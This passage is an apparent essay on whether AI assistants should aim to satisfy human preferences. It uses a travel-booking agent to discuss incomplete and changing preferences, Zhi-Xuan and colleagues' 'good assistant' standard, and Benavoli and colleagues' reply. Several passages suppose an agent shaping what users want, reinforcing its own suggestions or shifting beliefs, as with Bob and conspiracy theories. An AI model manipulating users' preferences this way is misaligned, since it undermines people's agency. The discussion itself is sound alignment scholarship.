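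Later work puts more emphasis on how preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a test based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to populations and describes how a system's recommendations can contaminate its later training data and make users more alike. Similar contamination could happen with a single traveller. If the agent books trains for a year and then treats those bookings as evidence, it will become more confident that the traveller likes trains, even if they only accepted what it offered.

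Building on Thornley's work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the agent incomplete preferences of its own, so that it ranks results only within the same sequence of contexts, such as the instructions it receives over time. If the same idea were applied to states of mind, the agent would compare bookings for a train lover with each other, and bookings for a bus lover with each other, but would never rank serving one above serving the other. It would then have no reason to turn a train lover into a bus lover, or the reverse, but also no reason to avoid doing so by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it remains unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

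### Whether preferences should be the target at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that an AI assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. A ranking omits the reasons behind it, so the agent may not know how to extend it to new options. Three travellers may all rank the train above the flight, one because of pollution, one because of legroom and one because of a fear of heights. If a roomy electric plane becomes available, the first two might switch to it, but the third would not.

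Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences can be incomplete, can change, and can be the product of oppressive or addictive surroundings. A person may also want to harm others. In all these cases, something other than the person's preferences has to determine what the agent should do, and they propose the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant admits what it doesn't know, helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is best, lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. They suggest that some current training already works like this, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like it.

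A defender of preference-based agents can accept much of this and still keep preferences as the target. Benavoli and colleagues reply to several common criticisms by dropping the assumptions that those criticisms target. Their agent allows for incomplete preferences and human error. It learns directly how people value uncertain actions, so it doesn't assume that they follow expected utility theory. The agent can also ask for reasons, which help it predict how the person would rank new options. Since an outcome includes everything the person cares about, it can include how the agent behaved. For example, a traveller might rather miss a good night train than be talked into taking it, and the agent can learn and respect that preference.

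Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant held to the good-assistant standard must still learn what each user wants. They also say that people planning travel are usually willing to trade comfort against time, so a single utility function may be good enough in that context. They think society should decide collectively what counts as good assistance, but a traveller who disagrees with the result might prefer an agent that follows their own wishes.

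This reply is convincing for incomplete preferences, because an agent can represent them and leave hard choices to the person. It is much weaker for preferences that the agent can change. Bob stops wanting to avoid conspiracy theories once he believes them, and a complete record of what he wanted at every moment wouldn't determine whether the agent should have served his earlier or later preferences. An agent that serves only the traveller's preferences also has no reason of its own to care about the passenger whose seat it takes.
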